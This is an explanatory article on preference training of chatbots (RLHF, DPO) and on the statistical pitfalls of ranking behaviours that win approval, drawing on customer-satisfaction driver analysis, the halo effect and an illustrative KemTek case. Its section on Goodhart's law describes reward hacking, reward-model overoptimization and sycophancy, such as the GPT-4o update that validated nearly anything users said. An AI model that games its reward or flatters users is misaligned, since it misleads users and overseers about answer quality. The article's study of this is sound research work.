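# Training AI models toward behaviours that win approval: quality gains and reward hacking

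## What it means for a behaviour to be associated with winning

Developers of AI chatbots train their models partly on people's choices. A person, or another model standing in for one, sees two answers to the same question and picks one. Training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. Over thousands of choices, behaviours such as greater length, bulleted lists, bold text or a warm tone turn up more often in winning answers than in losing ones. Diagnostic tools can list these behaviours, and a developer can train a model to show more of them. The answers may then get better, or they may only become more popular with the judges. Market researchers know this problem well, because firms also rank the "drivers" of customer satisfaction and spend money on the top ones.

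### How a model learns from choices

A language model first learns to predict text, so it can continue a document well but answers questions poorly. In an example from Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name and then ran on into calendar entries and scraps of web page. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped. Developers call this further training post-training. Lambert divides it into instruction tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning on choices between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Preference fine-tuning matters most here.

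Training toward behaviours that win approval uses preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for the one the evaluator preferred. The evaluator may be a paid annotator, a user or a model. In *Lecture 2* of the course that goes with the book, Lambert shows a pair of one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. The winner attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, while the loser mentions light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The winner is more precise, but it is also more formal and four words longer, and the label counts equally in favour of all three qualities.

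To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a hidden strength p, and A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives the usual form:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean an even chance of winning. A one-point lead means a 73% chance, and a two-point lead means 88%. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them.

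A reward model is a network that learns such scores from preference pairs. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and it is trained to minimise −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)), which shrinks as the winner's score rises relative to the loser's. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

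Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. They began from the known solution to the problem of maximising reward under that drift penalty, and rearranged it so that the reward stands alone on one side:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt x

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, π_ref is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the last term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, leaving a loss that developers can compute from the chatbot's own probabilities. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of winners relative to losers.

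Neither procedure includes a step for working out why an answer won. If winning answers contain more bold text, training pushes the model towards bold text, along with everything else that winning answers have in common.

### Driver analysis

Suppose a hotel asks guests to rate cleanliness, staff and price from 1 to 5, and then to rate the whole stay. An analyst calculates how closely each rating is associated with overall satisfaction and reports that cleanliness accounts for 50% of the explained variation, staff for 30% and price for 20%. Different formulas for these shares can give different results. Based on the report, the manager hires more cleaners.

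SurveyMonkey's *Using key driver analysis with your survey data* recommends that firms put investment and resources into the drivers that come out on top. It also wrongly explains a correlation coefficient as the amount by which the overall metric "will change" for each one-point change in a driver. A correlation describes how closely two sets of ratings move together across the guests who answered, not what happens to satisfaction after the hotel hires cleaners. The cleaner hotels may have better managers, who also fix the heating. Or guests who enjoyed their stay may give high marks to everything, which psychologists call the halo effect.

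The chatbot version has the same parts:

| | Hotel | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Thing judged | A stay | One answer against another |
| Possible drivers | Cleanliness, staff, price | Length, bold text, lists, warmth |
| Approval | Overall satisfaction rating | Vote for an answer |
| Action on the ranking | Spend on the top driver | Train the model to show more of the behaviour |
| Quality | Whether the room was in fact clean and the guest slept | Whether the answer is correct and the user finishes the task |

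The chatbot analyst has an advantage in measurement, because software can count the bold words in an answer without any information about which answer won. A hotel guest rates both cleanliness and the stay, so a good mood affects both ratings. The hotel manager, however, reads the ranking and decides what to do, while preference training acts on the association even if nobody has looked at it.

### Association, effect on approval, effect on quality

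The association between bold text and approval is how much more often answers with bold win than answers without it. The causal effect of bold on approval is how much the win rate would change if someone added bold to an answer and changed nothing else. Its causal effect on quality is how much that same edit would change how well the answer serves its purpose, by some measure other than the vote. The association can be positive even if bold has no effect on approval, and bold can raise approval without affecting quality.

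A behaviour can be associated with winning without having any effect on approval. Suppose a strong model answers 80% of questions correctly and always uses bold, while a weak model answers 50% correctly and never does. Evaluators judge only correctness and choose at random when both answers are right or both are wrong. The strong model alone is right on 40% of questions, the weak model alone is right on 10%, and evaluators choose at random on the remaining 50%. Bold answers therefore win 65% of comparisons. Removing the bold would not change the strong model's win rate, and training the weak model to use bold would not change how often it loses.

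Votes from real users show signs of this confounding. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) estimated how strongly several style features predicted a win on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Bold text had a coefficient of 0.056 when the regression included only formatting features, but 0.019 when it also included answer length. About two thirds of bold's apparent contribution came from the longer answers in which it tends to appear.

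Adding more variables does not always fix the analysis. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a simulation in which preference depends on content alone and a hidden factor drives both content and length. A regression on length and a noisy measure of content gave length a weight of about 0.53, although its true effect was zero. The regression attributed to length the effect of content that the noisy measure missed. Analysts of real answers face the same problem because nobody has a perfect measure of content.

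A behaviour can also affect approval without affecting quality. If someone asks for the capital of Australia and the answer is the single word "Canberra", putting it in bold makes it no more correct and no easier to find, yet an evaluator might still prefer the bold version. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested AI evaluators for this preference. They removed the bold from 200 answers and had each evaluator compare the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, favoured the bold version 89.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure ranged from 37.5% to 99.25% across the six other preference models, so the effect depends as much on the evaluator as on the bold text.

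Because this was an experiment, it establishes that bold text causes approval in most of those judges, but it did not test whether bold improves answers. In a long set of instructions, bolding the one step that erases a disk could keep a reader from losing data, and the experiment had no readers trying to follow instructions. It also did not test human judges. The evidence of Zhang and colleagues on human preferences comes from comparing the features of winning and losing answers, so it shows only an association.

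### Goodhart's law, reward hacking and sycophancy

The popular form of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Charles Goodhart, an economist, wrote in 1975 that a pattern seen in past data is liable to break down once somebody uses it "for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. Selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for noise (regressional). Pushing a proxy to extreme values can leave the region in which the old relationship held (extremal). Other agents with their own goals can exploit the proxy (adversarial). The fourth variant, causal, matters most for flagged behaviours, which a diagnostic tool reports as more common in winning answers. Here the proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, so acting on the proxy directly breaks the link.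 The paper's example is a teacher who raises test scores by altering the marks, which teaches the pupils nothing and makes the scores a worse measure of what they know.

The two imaginary models above show why adding a feature to answers differs from selecting answers that already have it. A user who always took the bold answer would be correct 80% of the time rather than 50%. If a developer added bold to the weak model's answers, they would be no more accurate, and the user could no longer rely on bold to pick the better answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers are both longer and better, a reward model may learn to score length, and training then yields longer answers that are no more informative.

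They also measured the general pattern. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges and labelled 100,000 pairs, smaller proxy reward models learned from those labels, and the researchers then optimised answers against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

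where d is the square root of a standard measure of distance from the original model, and α and β are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = α / 2β, and further optimisation costs more than it gains. So a proxy can be useful for a while, and early improvement is no guarantee about what comes later. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is merely useless for the goal, from a strong form in which it does harm. They prove that which of the two applies depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur.

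Reward hacking occurs when a system raises the score it is trained on without achieving what the score was meant to measure. The term does not imply intent. If bold text is the easiest way to raise the score, training will increase its use.

Sycophancy means flattering or agreeing with a user regardless of whether it is warranted. It can be a form of reward hacking, because people often approve of agreement. It gained public attention in April 2025, when OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update that validated nearly anything users told it. Agreeing with a user who is right makes for a good answer, so a diagnostic tool that reports only "agrees with the user" does not distinguish sycophancy from warranted agreement. Telling a user that their plan has a serious flaw can improve an answer but lead people to prefer a different one.

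### What to do with a list of winning behaviours

Some people would train models toward behaviours associated with winning because they think evaluators mostly reward quality. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert argues that how an answer presents information is part of its value, and that a model provides something of value when people enjoy using it. Starling Beta, a small model from 2024, climbed ten places on Chatbot Arena after preference training. Its answers also grew longer, in a way that Lambert thinks helped the people rating them. Lambert also notes that Alibaba's Qwen team reported in 2023 that DPO improved their models' results with human evaluators but worsened their benchmark scores. The argument for training toward these behaviours is strongest when the answer's purpose is the reader's experience, as with a poem or reassurance, and weakest when the answer needs to be factually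 correct.

Others regard the items on the list as preferences to keep out of training. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can change its formatting far more easily than it can improve its content, so even a mild preference for formatting grows under training. They raised the rate at which a reward model favoured lists from 51% to 77.5% by adding pairs that favoured lists, equal to only 0.7% of its original training data. Later work mostly starts from the same view. *DynaCF* (2026) tests reward models by rewriting winning answers to neutralise formatting, wordiness or tone while keeping the content, and treats any large change in score as a defect. This is reasonable for wordiness but less clearly so for tone, since a frightened patient may need an answer in a particular tone. The direction of a preference can also vary. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling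 in RLHF* (2026) found that standard reward models scored longer answers lower on mathematical reasoning.

The remaining position is that the association cannot settle the matter without an experiment. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) give three conditions under which an analyst could do without one. The recorded vote must be the vote that person would give to that pair, no hidden factor may influence both which answers people see and how they vote, and every combination of features must have some chance of appearing. Ordinary preference data often fail the last two conditions. For example, medical experts ask specialist questions, receive answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other users do, so a model trained on the pooled votes may learn that jargon pleases everyone. Questions about work mostly draw formal answers, which leaves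 few informal ones to compare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call for targeted interventions, and LMSYS, which described its own analysis as "still observational", planned randomised trials.

This last position is the most convincing, though an experiment on votes alone measures only the effect on approval. Measuring the effect on quality requires a second test, such as checking the answers or observing what users manage to do with them. It also requires a behaviour that researchers can change without changing anything else. Bold text is easy to isolate because software can remove it without changing the words. Worked reasoning, which LMSYS says may make an answer both longer and better, is harder to isolate because deleting it changes the content.

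## How relative-importance scores are computed and what they cannot show

Analysts often have to work out the importance of each attribute from a table of ratings, without an experiment. A driver analysis usually covers 10 to 20 attributes, according to Sawtooth Software, a maker of survey tools.

### Why correlated attributes make regression weights unstable

A regression finds the weights that best predict the overall rating from a weighted sum of the attribute ratings. In the hotel survey, the weight on cleanliness estimates how much more satisfied one guest is than another who rates cleanliness one point lower and everything else the same. Estimating this weight depends on guests who differ on cleanliness but agree on the rest, and there are few such guests when the attributes are strongly correlated.

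With two attributes, and every rating rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the weight on cleanliness is

b₁ = (r₁ − r₁₂ r₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of cleanliness and staff with satisfaction, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Suppose r₁₂ is 0.9. If both attributes correlate 0.50 with satisfaction, each gets a weight of 0.26. If the next survey happens to produce correlations of 0.53 and 0.47, cleanliness gets 0.56 and staff gets −0.04. The first report tells the manager that the two matter equally, the second that friendlier staff put guests off slightly. Sampling error in a survey of 100 guests can easily cause a swing like that. Customer ratings at KemTek, a company that tried out a quality programme in two countries, also yielded unreliable weights.

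Correlation between attributes makes the weights imprecise but does not bias them. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2021) points out that this correlation widens the error around a regression coefficient without changing the coefficient itself. A large enough survey would resolve the imprecision.

When the attributes are uncorrelated, analysts can get a stable ranking from the survey they have by squaring each attribute's own correlation with satisfaction. Delicado and Pachón-García (2025) note in *Functional relevance based on the continuous Shapley value* that this works because the squares then add up to R-squared, the share of the variation in the overall rating that the whole model explains. In the first hotel survey, where the attributes are correlated, the squares add up to 0.50, but the two attributes together explain only 0.26 of the variation. The two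 attributes explain mostly the same variation, so someone has to decide how to divide the overlap between them.

### Averaging over orderings

Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed a rule in 1980. Put the attributes into the regression one at a time, record how much R-squared rises as each goes in, repeat this for every possible order, and average. An attribute that goes in early gets credit for the overlap, and one that goes in late gets only what it adds to the others. The average for attribute i is

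φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ P∖{i} of [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ R²(S ∪ {i}) − R²(S) ]

P is the set of all p attributes, S is any group of them that leaves out i, |S| is its size, and R²(S) is the R-squared of a regression on S alone. The factor containing factorials is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three attributes, i comes first in a third of the orderings and last in another third, and each of the other two attributes is the only one before it in a sixth.

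Lloyd Shapley had introduced the same formula in game theory in 1953 to divide the winnings of cooperating players. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, trace how statisticians kept rediscovering it under new names. Stufken noticed the connection with Shapley in 1992, and Lipovetsky and Conklin explicitly applied the Shapley value to regression in 2001. Shapley had proved that his formula is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the total. Two players who contribute equally to every group get equal shares. A "dummy" player, who adds nothing to any group, gets nothing. If the players play two games, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

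Budescu's dominance analysis (1993) uses the same regressions more cautiously. One attribute completely dominates another if it adds more R-squared to every group of attributes that contains neither. If cleanliness adds more to some groups and staff adds more to others, neither completely dominates, and the analyst can report that the data show no clear order. Averaging the contributions gives the same numbers as the formula above, so it produces a ranking even in this case.

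This method requires 1,024 regressions for ten attributes and more than a million for twenty, so Lipovetsky and Conklin suggested averaging over a random sample of orderings. Johnson's relative weights (2000) are a shortcut. Johnson replaced the correlated attributes with uncorrelated stand-ins, each as close as possible to its original, and ran a single regression on them. He then divided the variation explained by each stand-in among the original attributes, in proportion to how much variation each attribute shares with that stand-in.

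Ordinary R-squared applies to a continuous rating, but a chatbot vote is a win or a loss, so analysts have to choose a substitute, and their choice affects the importance shares. Acemoglu and colleagues show that one popular substitute, the log-likelihood, does not start at zero for a model without attributes, so the contributions don't add up to the total. They recommend a measure that equals R-squared in ordinary regression and equals McFadden's index, a standard measure of fit, for wins and losses. They also warn that an attribute can have a large share of the importance in a model that explains very little. For example, an attribute with 60% of the importance in a model that explains 5% of the variation accounts for 3% of the variation.

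### A behaviour with no effect and 18% of the importance

Suppose that evaluators' approval of an answer depends only on whether it is correct, and that approval and correctness have a correlation of 0.7. Formatting has no effect on approval, but models that answer correctly also tend to format well, so formatting has a correlation of 0.6 with correctness. Its correlation with approval is therefore 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

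Correctness alone gives an R-squared of 0.49. Formatting alone gives 0.42² = 0.176. The two together give 0.49, since formatting adds nothing once correctness is in the model. There are only two orderings to average:

| Order of entry | Added by correctness | Added by formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, then formatting | 0.490 | 0.000 |
| Formatting, then correctness | 0.314 | 0.176 |
| Average | 0.402 | 0.088 |

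Formatting gets 0.088 of 0.49, or 18% of the importance, although changing it would not win any extra votes. Johnson's method gives the same answer. The stand-in for correctness shares 90% of its variation with correctness and 10% with formatting, and the reverse holds for the stand-in for formatting. The two stand-ins explain 0.441 and 0.049 of the variation in approval, respectively, so formatting gets 10% of 0.441 plus 90% of 0.049, which is 0.088.

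Shapley's dummy-player condition does not prevent formatting from receiving a positive score, because it requires a zero score only for attributes that add nothing to any model. Formatting adds nothing to a model that contains correctness, but it does add something to a model that contains no attributes. Its whole score comes from the regression that leaves correctness out.

An ordinary regression weight would correctly be zero here. But suppose instead that laying an answer out in steps makes a model more likely to reach the correct result, while evaluators still care only about correctness. With the same three correlations, the regression weight is still zero and the importance share is still 18%, but raising formatting by one standard deviation would now raise approval by 0.42 standard deviations. Both scores are computed from the correlations, which are the same whether or not formatting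 affects approval. More data would not help because, as *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* points out, observations cannot reveal the effect of an intervention without some assumption about causes.

Verdinelli and Wasserman have two objections to using Shapley values in regression. Shapley values average over many models, most of which leave out important attributes and fit badly, and they see no reason why such models should count. They also show that Shapley values fail to deal with correlation between attributes, even though dealing with it is the main reason to use them. In their example, d attributes are perfectly correlated, and the outcome depends on only one of them, with weight β. That attribute gets an importance of β²/d, so if there are ten attributes, it gets a tenth of the credit and the other nine get the rest.

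A similar but milder problem arises when an analyst counts both bullet points and the lines that start with a bullet, and so measures formatting twice. In the example, adding the second, identical measure raises formatting's combined share from 18% to 24%, and nine identical measures would raise it to 32%. Measuring correctness twice would lower formatting's share to 12%. So formatting's importance score depends partly on how many measures of formatting the study includes.

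Groemping's *Relative Importance for Linear Regression in R* presents a software package with six importance measures and recommends two, the average over orderings and a newer alternative from Feldman (2005). Feldman's measure weights the orderings unequally, so an attribute whose regression weight is zero gets a share of zero. In the example above, formatting gets 18% from the average over orderings and 0% from Feldman's measure. Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer to estimate how much an attribute would matter if it were independent of the others, which also gives formatting zero. That quantity is hard to estimate when attributes are strongly correlated, because there are few cases in which one is high and the other low. No method did well throughout their simulations, and they call the question of Shapley values "far from settled".

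### Controlling for badly measured quality

Feldman's measure and the plain regression weight are both right in the first version of the example because the analyst knew exactly how correct each answer was. In practice, analysts have only a grade from a person or a model, and grades contain errors. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects true differences in what is being measured. If grades had a reliability of 0.5, the scores of two graders who erred independently would correlate at only 0.5.

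Noise of that size weakens the correlation of measured correctness with approval from 0.7 to 0.495, and its correlation with formatting from 0.6 to 0.424. Formatting's own correlation with approval stays at 0.42, because software counts bullets without error. Its regression weight becomes

(0.42 − 0.495 × 0.424) / (1 − 0.424²) = 0.21 / 0.82 = 0.26

The evaluators have not changed, and formatting still has no effect. But a well-formatted answer is more likely to be correct than its noisy grade indicates, so the regression gives formatting some of the weight that belongs to correctness. Length got its false weight in the earlier simulation for the same reason.

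| Reliability of the correctness grade | Regression weight of formatting | R-squared | Formatting's share (average over orderings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 39% |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 56% |

When the reliability of the grades falls below 0.36, formatting overtakes correctness and ranks first. Collecting more votes would not help, because the errors come from the grades. Switching to Feldman's measure would not help either, since it gives formatting 31% at a reliability of 0.5.

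An analyst who knows the reliability can correct for this by dividing each of the weakened correlations by the square root of the reliability, which restores 0.7 and 0.6 and returns formatting's weight to zero. But a wrong estimate of the reliability gives a wrong weight. If the true reliability is 0.5 and the analyst assumes 0.6, formatting keeps a weight of 0.10. If the analyst assumes 0.4, formatting gets a weight of −0.19, which wrongly suggests that evaluators dislike it. The correction also assumes that the grading errors are random, which they often aren't when the same person grades the parts and the whole.

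### The halo effect

The US Federal Trade Commission accused the maker of Wonder Bread of misleading the public about the bread's nutritional value. Both sides agreed that some people believed it was more nutritious than rival loaves. The company said these people thought well of its nutrition because they liked the brand in general. Beckwith, Kassarjian and Lehmann use the case to introduce the halo effect in *Halo Effects in Marketing Research*. The psychologist Edward Thorndike had found surprisingly large halo effects in 1920.

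Nisbett and Wilson demonstrated the halo effect in a 1977 experiment. Students watched one of two filmed interviews with the same instructor, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Those who saw the warm version found the instructor's appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. Beckwith and colleagues add that the participants believed their views on the separate attributes had produced their overall judgement, when the reverse was true. Asking customers why they are satisfied would therefore not expose the effect.

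Driver analysis assumes that guests form an overall view by adding up cleanliness, staff and price. Suppose instead that none of these affects satisfaction and that guests' general mood determines every rating. If the staff rating correlates 0.8 with overall satisfaction and the price rating 0.6, and the two ratings are related only through mood, a regression gives weights of 0.67 and 0.28 and an R-squared of 0.70. Averaging over orderings gives staff 70% of the importance and price 30%. Staff comes first only because guests' answers about staff follow their mood more closely. Although the model fits well, a manager who spent money on improving staff or price would not raise satisfaction.

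Researchers disagree about how large the halo effect is in practice. Beckwith and Lehmann tried to measure it in marketing data in 1975, using the average rating across people as a guide to what an object was really like. Huber and James replied that this average is biased, because a popular object has more fans and each fan rates it too highly. Johansson, MacLachlan and Yalch (1976), in *Halo Effects in Multiattribute Attitude Models*, argued that the data could not properly test for halo at all. The evidence on cars also conflicts. The Roper Organization reported that drivers with worse fuel economy also complained of less comfortable seats, while Moore and James found very little halo in 34 students' ratings of cars.

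*Halo in customer satisfaction measures* (2003) describes the halo effect as particularly acute for services with many ambiguous attributes or "credence" attributes, which customers can't judge even after using the service, such as the quality of a surgeon's work. For a chatbot user who asks about an unfamiliar subject, correctness is a credence attribute. Someone who likes a neatly laid-out answer may also grade it as more accurate, and a regression on those grades would attribute to accuracy approval that came from the layout. A halo in the grades can therefore hide a real effect of formatting, whereas random errors in the grades made formatting look too important.

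Büschken, Otter and Allenby (2013), in *The Dimensionality of Customer Satisfaction Survey Responses and Implications for Driver Analysis*, look for signs of halo in the pattern of the ratings. The ratings should vary in many different ways if guests judge each attribute separately, but rise and fall together if a general impression produces them all, as people's ratings of chatbots largely did in the HUMAINE study. Regression is appropriate only when the attribute ratings produce the overall rating. Their statistical model allows for both kinds of respondent in a single survey, and for differences in how people use the rating scale. They fitted it to surveys about hospitals, an academic programme, smartphones and theme parks, and concluded that an analyst who ignores the mixture of respondents cannot draw meaningful conclusions about what drives satisfaction.

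An earlier version, *Do We Halo or Form?* (Bueschken, Otter and Allenby, 2011), found that separating out the haloed answers from two surveys made the estimated driver effects stronger. So halo doesn't always exaggerate the results of a driver analysis. Mixing haloed respondents with those who weigh up the attributes can also weaken a relationship that exists in the second group. The method is limited because honest ratings can rise together too. A hotel with a good manager, for example, may have clean rooms, friendly staff and fair prices. Beckwith and colleagues had already warned that this natural correlation is hard to separate from halo.

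### Why good predictions do not vouch for the weights

Analysts usually check a model by fitting it to part of the data and testing its predictions on the rest. Ebbes, Papies and van Heerde (2011), in *The sense and non-sense of holdout sample validation*, show that analysts who rely on this test can choose the wrong model when their purpose is to decide what to change.

If a kiosk owner raises the price of ice cream on hot days, a simple regression will find that high prices go with high sales. Because price carries information about the weather, the regression predicts next summer's sales well as long as the owner keeps the same habit. But it is a bad guide to setting prices, because it wrongly suggests that raising them increases sales. Instrumental variables, a method used in economics, estimates the effect of price only from changes unrelated to demand, such as those caused by a rise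 in the cost of milk. This comes closer to the true effect of price, but it predicts next summer's sales less well because it doesn't use the information about the weather.

For a single attribute with a variance of 1, the results of Ebbes and colleagues come down to a few terms. Let σ² be the variance of everything else that affects the outcome, and s the covariance of those other influences with the attribute. In large samples the average squared prediction errors are:

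| Hidden data | Simple regression | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Same habits as before | σ² − s² | σ² |
| Attribute set independently of everything else | σ² + s² | σ² |

The simple regression wins the usual test by exactly as much as it loses when somebody starts setting the attribute independently.

In the formatting example, an analyst with no measure of correctness who regresses approval on formatting gets a weight of 0.42, although the true effect is zero. On new votes from the same chatbots, the regression's error is 0.82, compared with 1.00 for a model with the true weight. If developers then add formatting to answers regardless of whether they are correct, the regression's error rises to 1.18, while the other model's stays at 1.00. A reward model that accurately predicts held-out preference pairs has done well in the first situation, where the votes come from the same chatbots,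 but training a chatbot to raise the reward model's score creates the conditions in which the regression's error rose.

*Eye on the Prize* (2020), a post on an econometrics blog, tests the pattern by simulation. In the data used for fitting, the correlation between the attribute and the unmeasured influences was 0.25. The author varied this correlation in the hidden data, with 10,000 runs for each setting. Simple regression predicted better when the hidden correlation was 0.5 or 0.25, and the corrected model predicted better when it was 0, −0.25 or −0.5. The author concludes that simple regression does better when the correlation keeps its direction. The formula of Ebbes and colleagues is stricter, requiring the correlation in the hidden data to be more than half that in the fitting data, which here means above 0.125.

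Researchers overlooked this for years. The web appendix to *The Sense and Non-sense of Holdout Sample Validation* lists 26 marketing papers that corrected their estimates for such problems and also tested predictions on held-out data. Several presented better predictions as support for the corrected model. The appendix adds that R-squared favours the uncorrected model for the same reason. This affects importance scores because an attribute's share of R-squared depends on the information it carries about the outcome, whatever the source of that information.

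Ebbes and colleagues recommend testing such models on data in which the attribute varies independently of the unmeasured influences, as it does in an experiment. They also show how to construct a substitute from repeated observations when those influences are only lasting differences, for instance between shops observed over many weeks. The equivalent for chatbots would be to compare plain and formatted answers from the same chatbot. This would remove differences in overall ability, but not a chatbot's tendency to format an answer better when it knows the answer better.

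### What defenders claim for the scores

Most people who use importance scores know that correlation isn't causation. They say the scores show which attributes go with satisfaction and help a firm decide where to look first. Mittal's *Positive Feedback* describes a survey of car owners in which only 5 of 30 attributes were key drivers: roominess, accessories, handling, transmission and brakes. The shorter list helps because a company can't work on all 30 at once. Mittal advises against ranking attributes by their simple correlations and recommends methods that adjust for the relationships between attributes.

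Some of this advice would improve any analysis. A document-delivery company found that "reliable delivery" was too vague to act on, learned from interviews that customers meant delivery within two days, and put that in the survey instead. Answers to a specific, checkable question are less prone to the halo effect. Mittal also reports that comfort was eight times more important to business travellers on long international trips than to other airline passengers, so a single list of priorities can be wrong for many of the people it covers. Mittal says that narrowing the list enabled the firms to raise satisfaction with fewer resources, but gives no before-and-after figures and no comparison with firms that chose their priorities another way.

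*The Importance of Variable Importance* (Coleman, 2022) proposes using importance to measure an attribute's practical effect, or "oomph", and to help plan interventions. The formatting example counts against this, because formatting had no practical effect there but had an importance of 18%, or 39% with noisy grades. The review *Variable importance in regression models* (2015) finds no convincing theoretical basis for any of the measures, but considers some of them useful for "a crude assessment" when nobody has a good theory of the subject.

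That modest version is defensible if the firm or developer uses the list to decide which behaviours to test first. A useless behaviour near the top then wastes one test. The greater danger is missing a useful behaviour near the bottom. In the version of the example where formatting helps a model reach the right answer, formatting has a regression weight of zero and a score of zero on Feldman's measure, so a developer who tests only the top-ranked behaviours would never try it.

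## A quality programme tested in two countries: KemTek

A firm can test whether acting on its list of customer needs works by doing so in some places and not others. KemTek, an illustrative company, sells to retailers in the United States and Spain. The case and its figures show how to read such a test and are not evidence about what training achieves. KemTek lists 17 needs of its retailers, picks five, and sets up a training programme to meet them better. It runs the programme in some cities in each country but not others, and collects ratings from retailers in both groups of cities before and after.

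### Comparing cities before and after

A plain before-and-after comparison would credit the training with everything else that happened in the meantime, such as a price cut or the arrival of a competitor. The cities without the programme help to separate the two:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before)

Suppose the average rating for prompt delivery rises from 3.5 to 4.1 in the treated cities and from 3.6 to 3.8 in the untreated cities. The 0.2 rise in the untreated cities is an estimate of how much ratings in the treated cities would have risen without the training, so the estimated effect of the training is 0.4. The treated cities' lower starting rating doesn't affect this estimate because the calculation uses only the changes.

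Unless KemTek chooses the treated cities at random, this calculation is right only if those cities would have changed as much as the untreated ones without the programme. This may not hold if, for example, managers send the programme to the cities with the worst ratings, because some of those ratings were low by bad luck and would have recovered anyway. Retailers in the same city also share a local economy, so 200 of them provide less information about the programme than 200 retailers who each had a separate chance of receiving it.

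### Five needs that the training could not change

Retailers who like the newly trained staff may give KemTek better marks for everything, including things that have not changed. Comparing cities with training to cities without it doesn't remove this halo effect, because it occurs only where staff were trained.

Suppose KemTek's list includes five needs that the programme cannot affect. If ratings of those needs rise more in the treated cities than elsewhere, something other than better performance on them must be the cause. If that difference is 0.15 in the delivery example, subtracting it from 0.4 leaves an estimated improvement in delivery of 0.25.

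Medical researchers call this kind of measure a negative control outcome. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* (Núñez and Matthews, 2025) defines it as an outcome that the treatment is known not to affect, or could not plausibly affect, so any association between the two must come from bias. A chatbot developer could do the same by asking users to rate something that retraining did not change, such as how fast the page loads. If that rating rises along with the accuracy rating, both may have risen simply because users like the new version more.

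*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a negative control outcome. The treatment must not affect it, and it must be open to the same biases as the outcome of interest. Nobody can test the second condition directly, and few researchers justify it. The paper cites a review of 184 papers with negative controls, only 4.3% of which explained why the biases should be the same.

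A bias that affects both outcomes may not affect them equally, as Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) point out in *Negative controls*. Suppose the training improves nothing but raises retailers' general opinion of KemTek by 0.5. Ratings of a vague need such as "helpful staff" might rise by 80% of that change, or 0.40, and ratings of a concrete one such as "correct invoices" by only 40%, or 0.20. Subtracting the second rise from the first then shows an improvement of 0.20 that never happened. Two biases can also cancel out. If prices went up in the treated cities while the halo effect raised every rating, the rating for price might not change, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that there was no halo effect.

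The subtraction is also harder to justify for overall satisfaction than for a single need. Suppose the training really makes retailers happier, and their happiness raises their ratings of the unaffected needs. Subtracting that increase from the rise in overall satisfaction would remove part of a real gain.

### Results in the United States and Spain

With five needs targeted and five out of reach, seven remain that the programme does not target but might affect. Suppose the comparison gives these results:

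| Illustrative change in ratings | United States | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Five targeted needs | +0.38 | +0.60 |
| Other related needs | 0.00 | +0.48 |
| Overall satisfaction | +0.15 (not significant) | +0.57 |

In the United States, retailers notice an improvement only in the needs that KemTek worked on. A halo effect would probably have raised the related needs too, so KemTek could reasonably conclude that the training worked as intended. It would have weaker grounds for concluding that overall satisfaction rose, because chance could explain a rise of 0.15. It also could not conclude that satisfaction stayed the same. If the result missed the usual 5% threshold, the 95% confidence interval around 0.15 includes zero and, because such intervals are normally symmetric, also extends to at least 0.30.

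A manager who looked only at the five targeted ratings would call the American programme a success. A developer would make the same mistake by training a chatbot to use more worked examples and checking only that it now uses more of them. Neither would know whether the overall judgement had also improved, which was the reason for choosing those targets.

The effects in Spain are larger and much broader. Needs outside the training improve almost as much as the targeted ones, and so does overall satisfaction. Spain's result is better in terms of satisfaction, but its cause is harder to identify.

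### Satisfaction that the list could not explain

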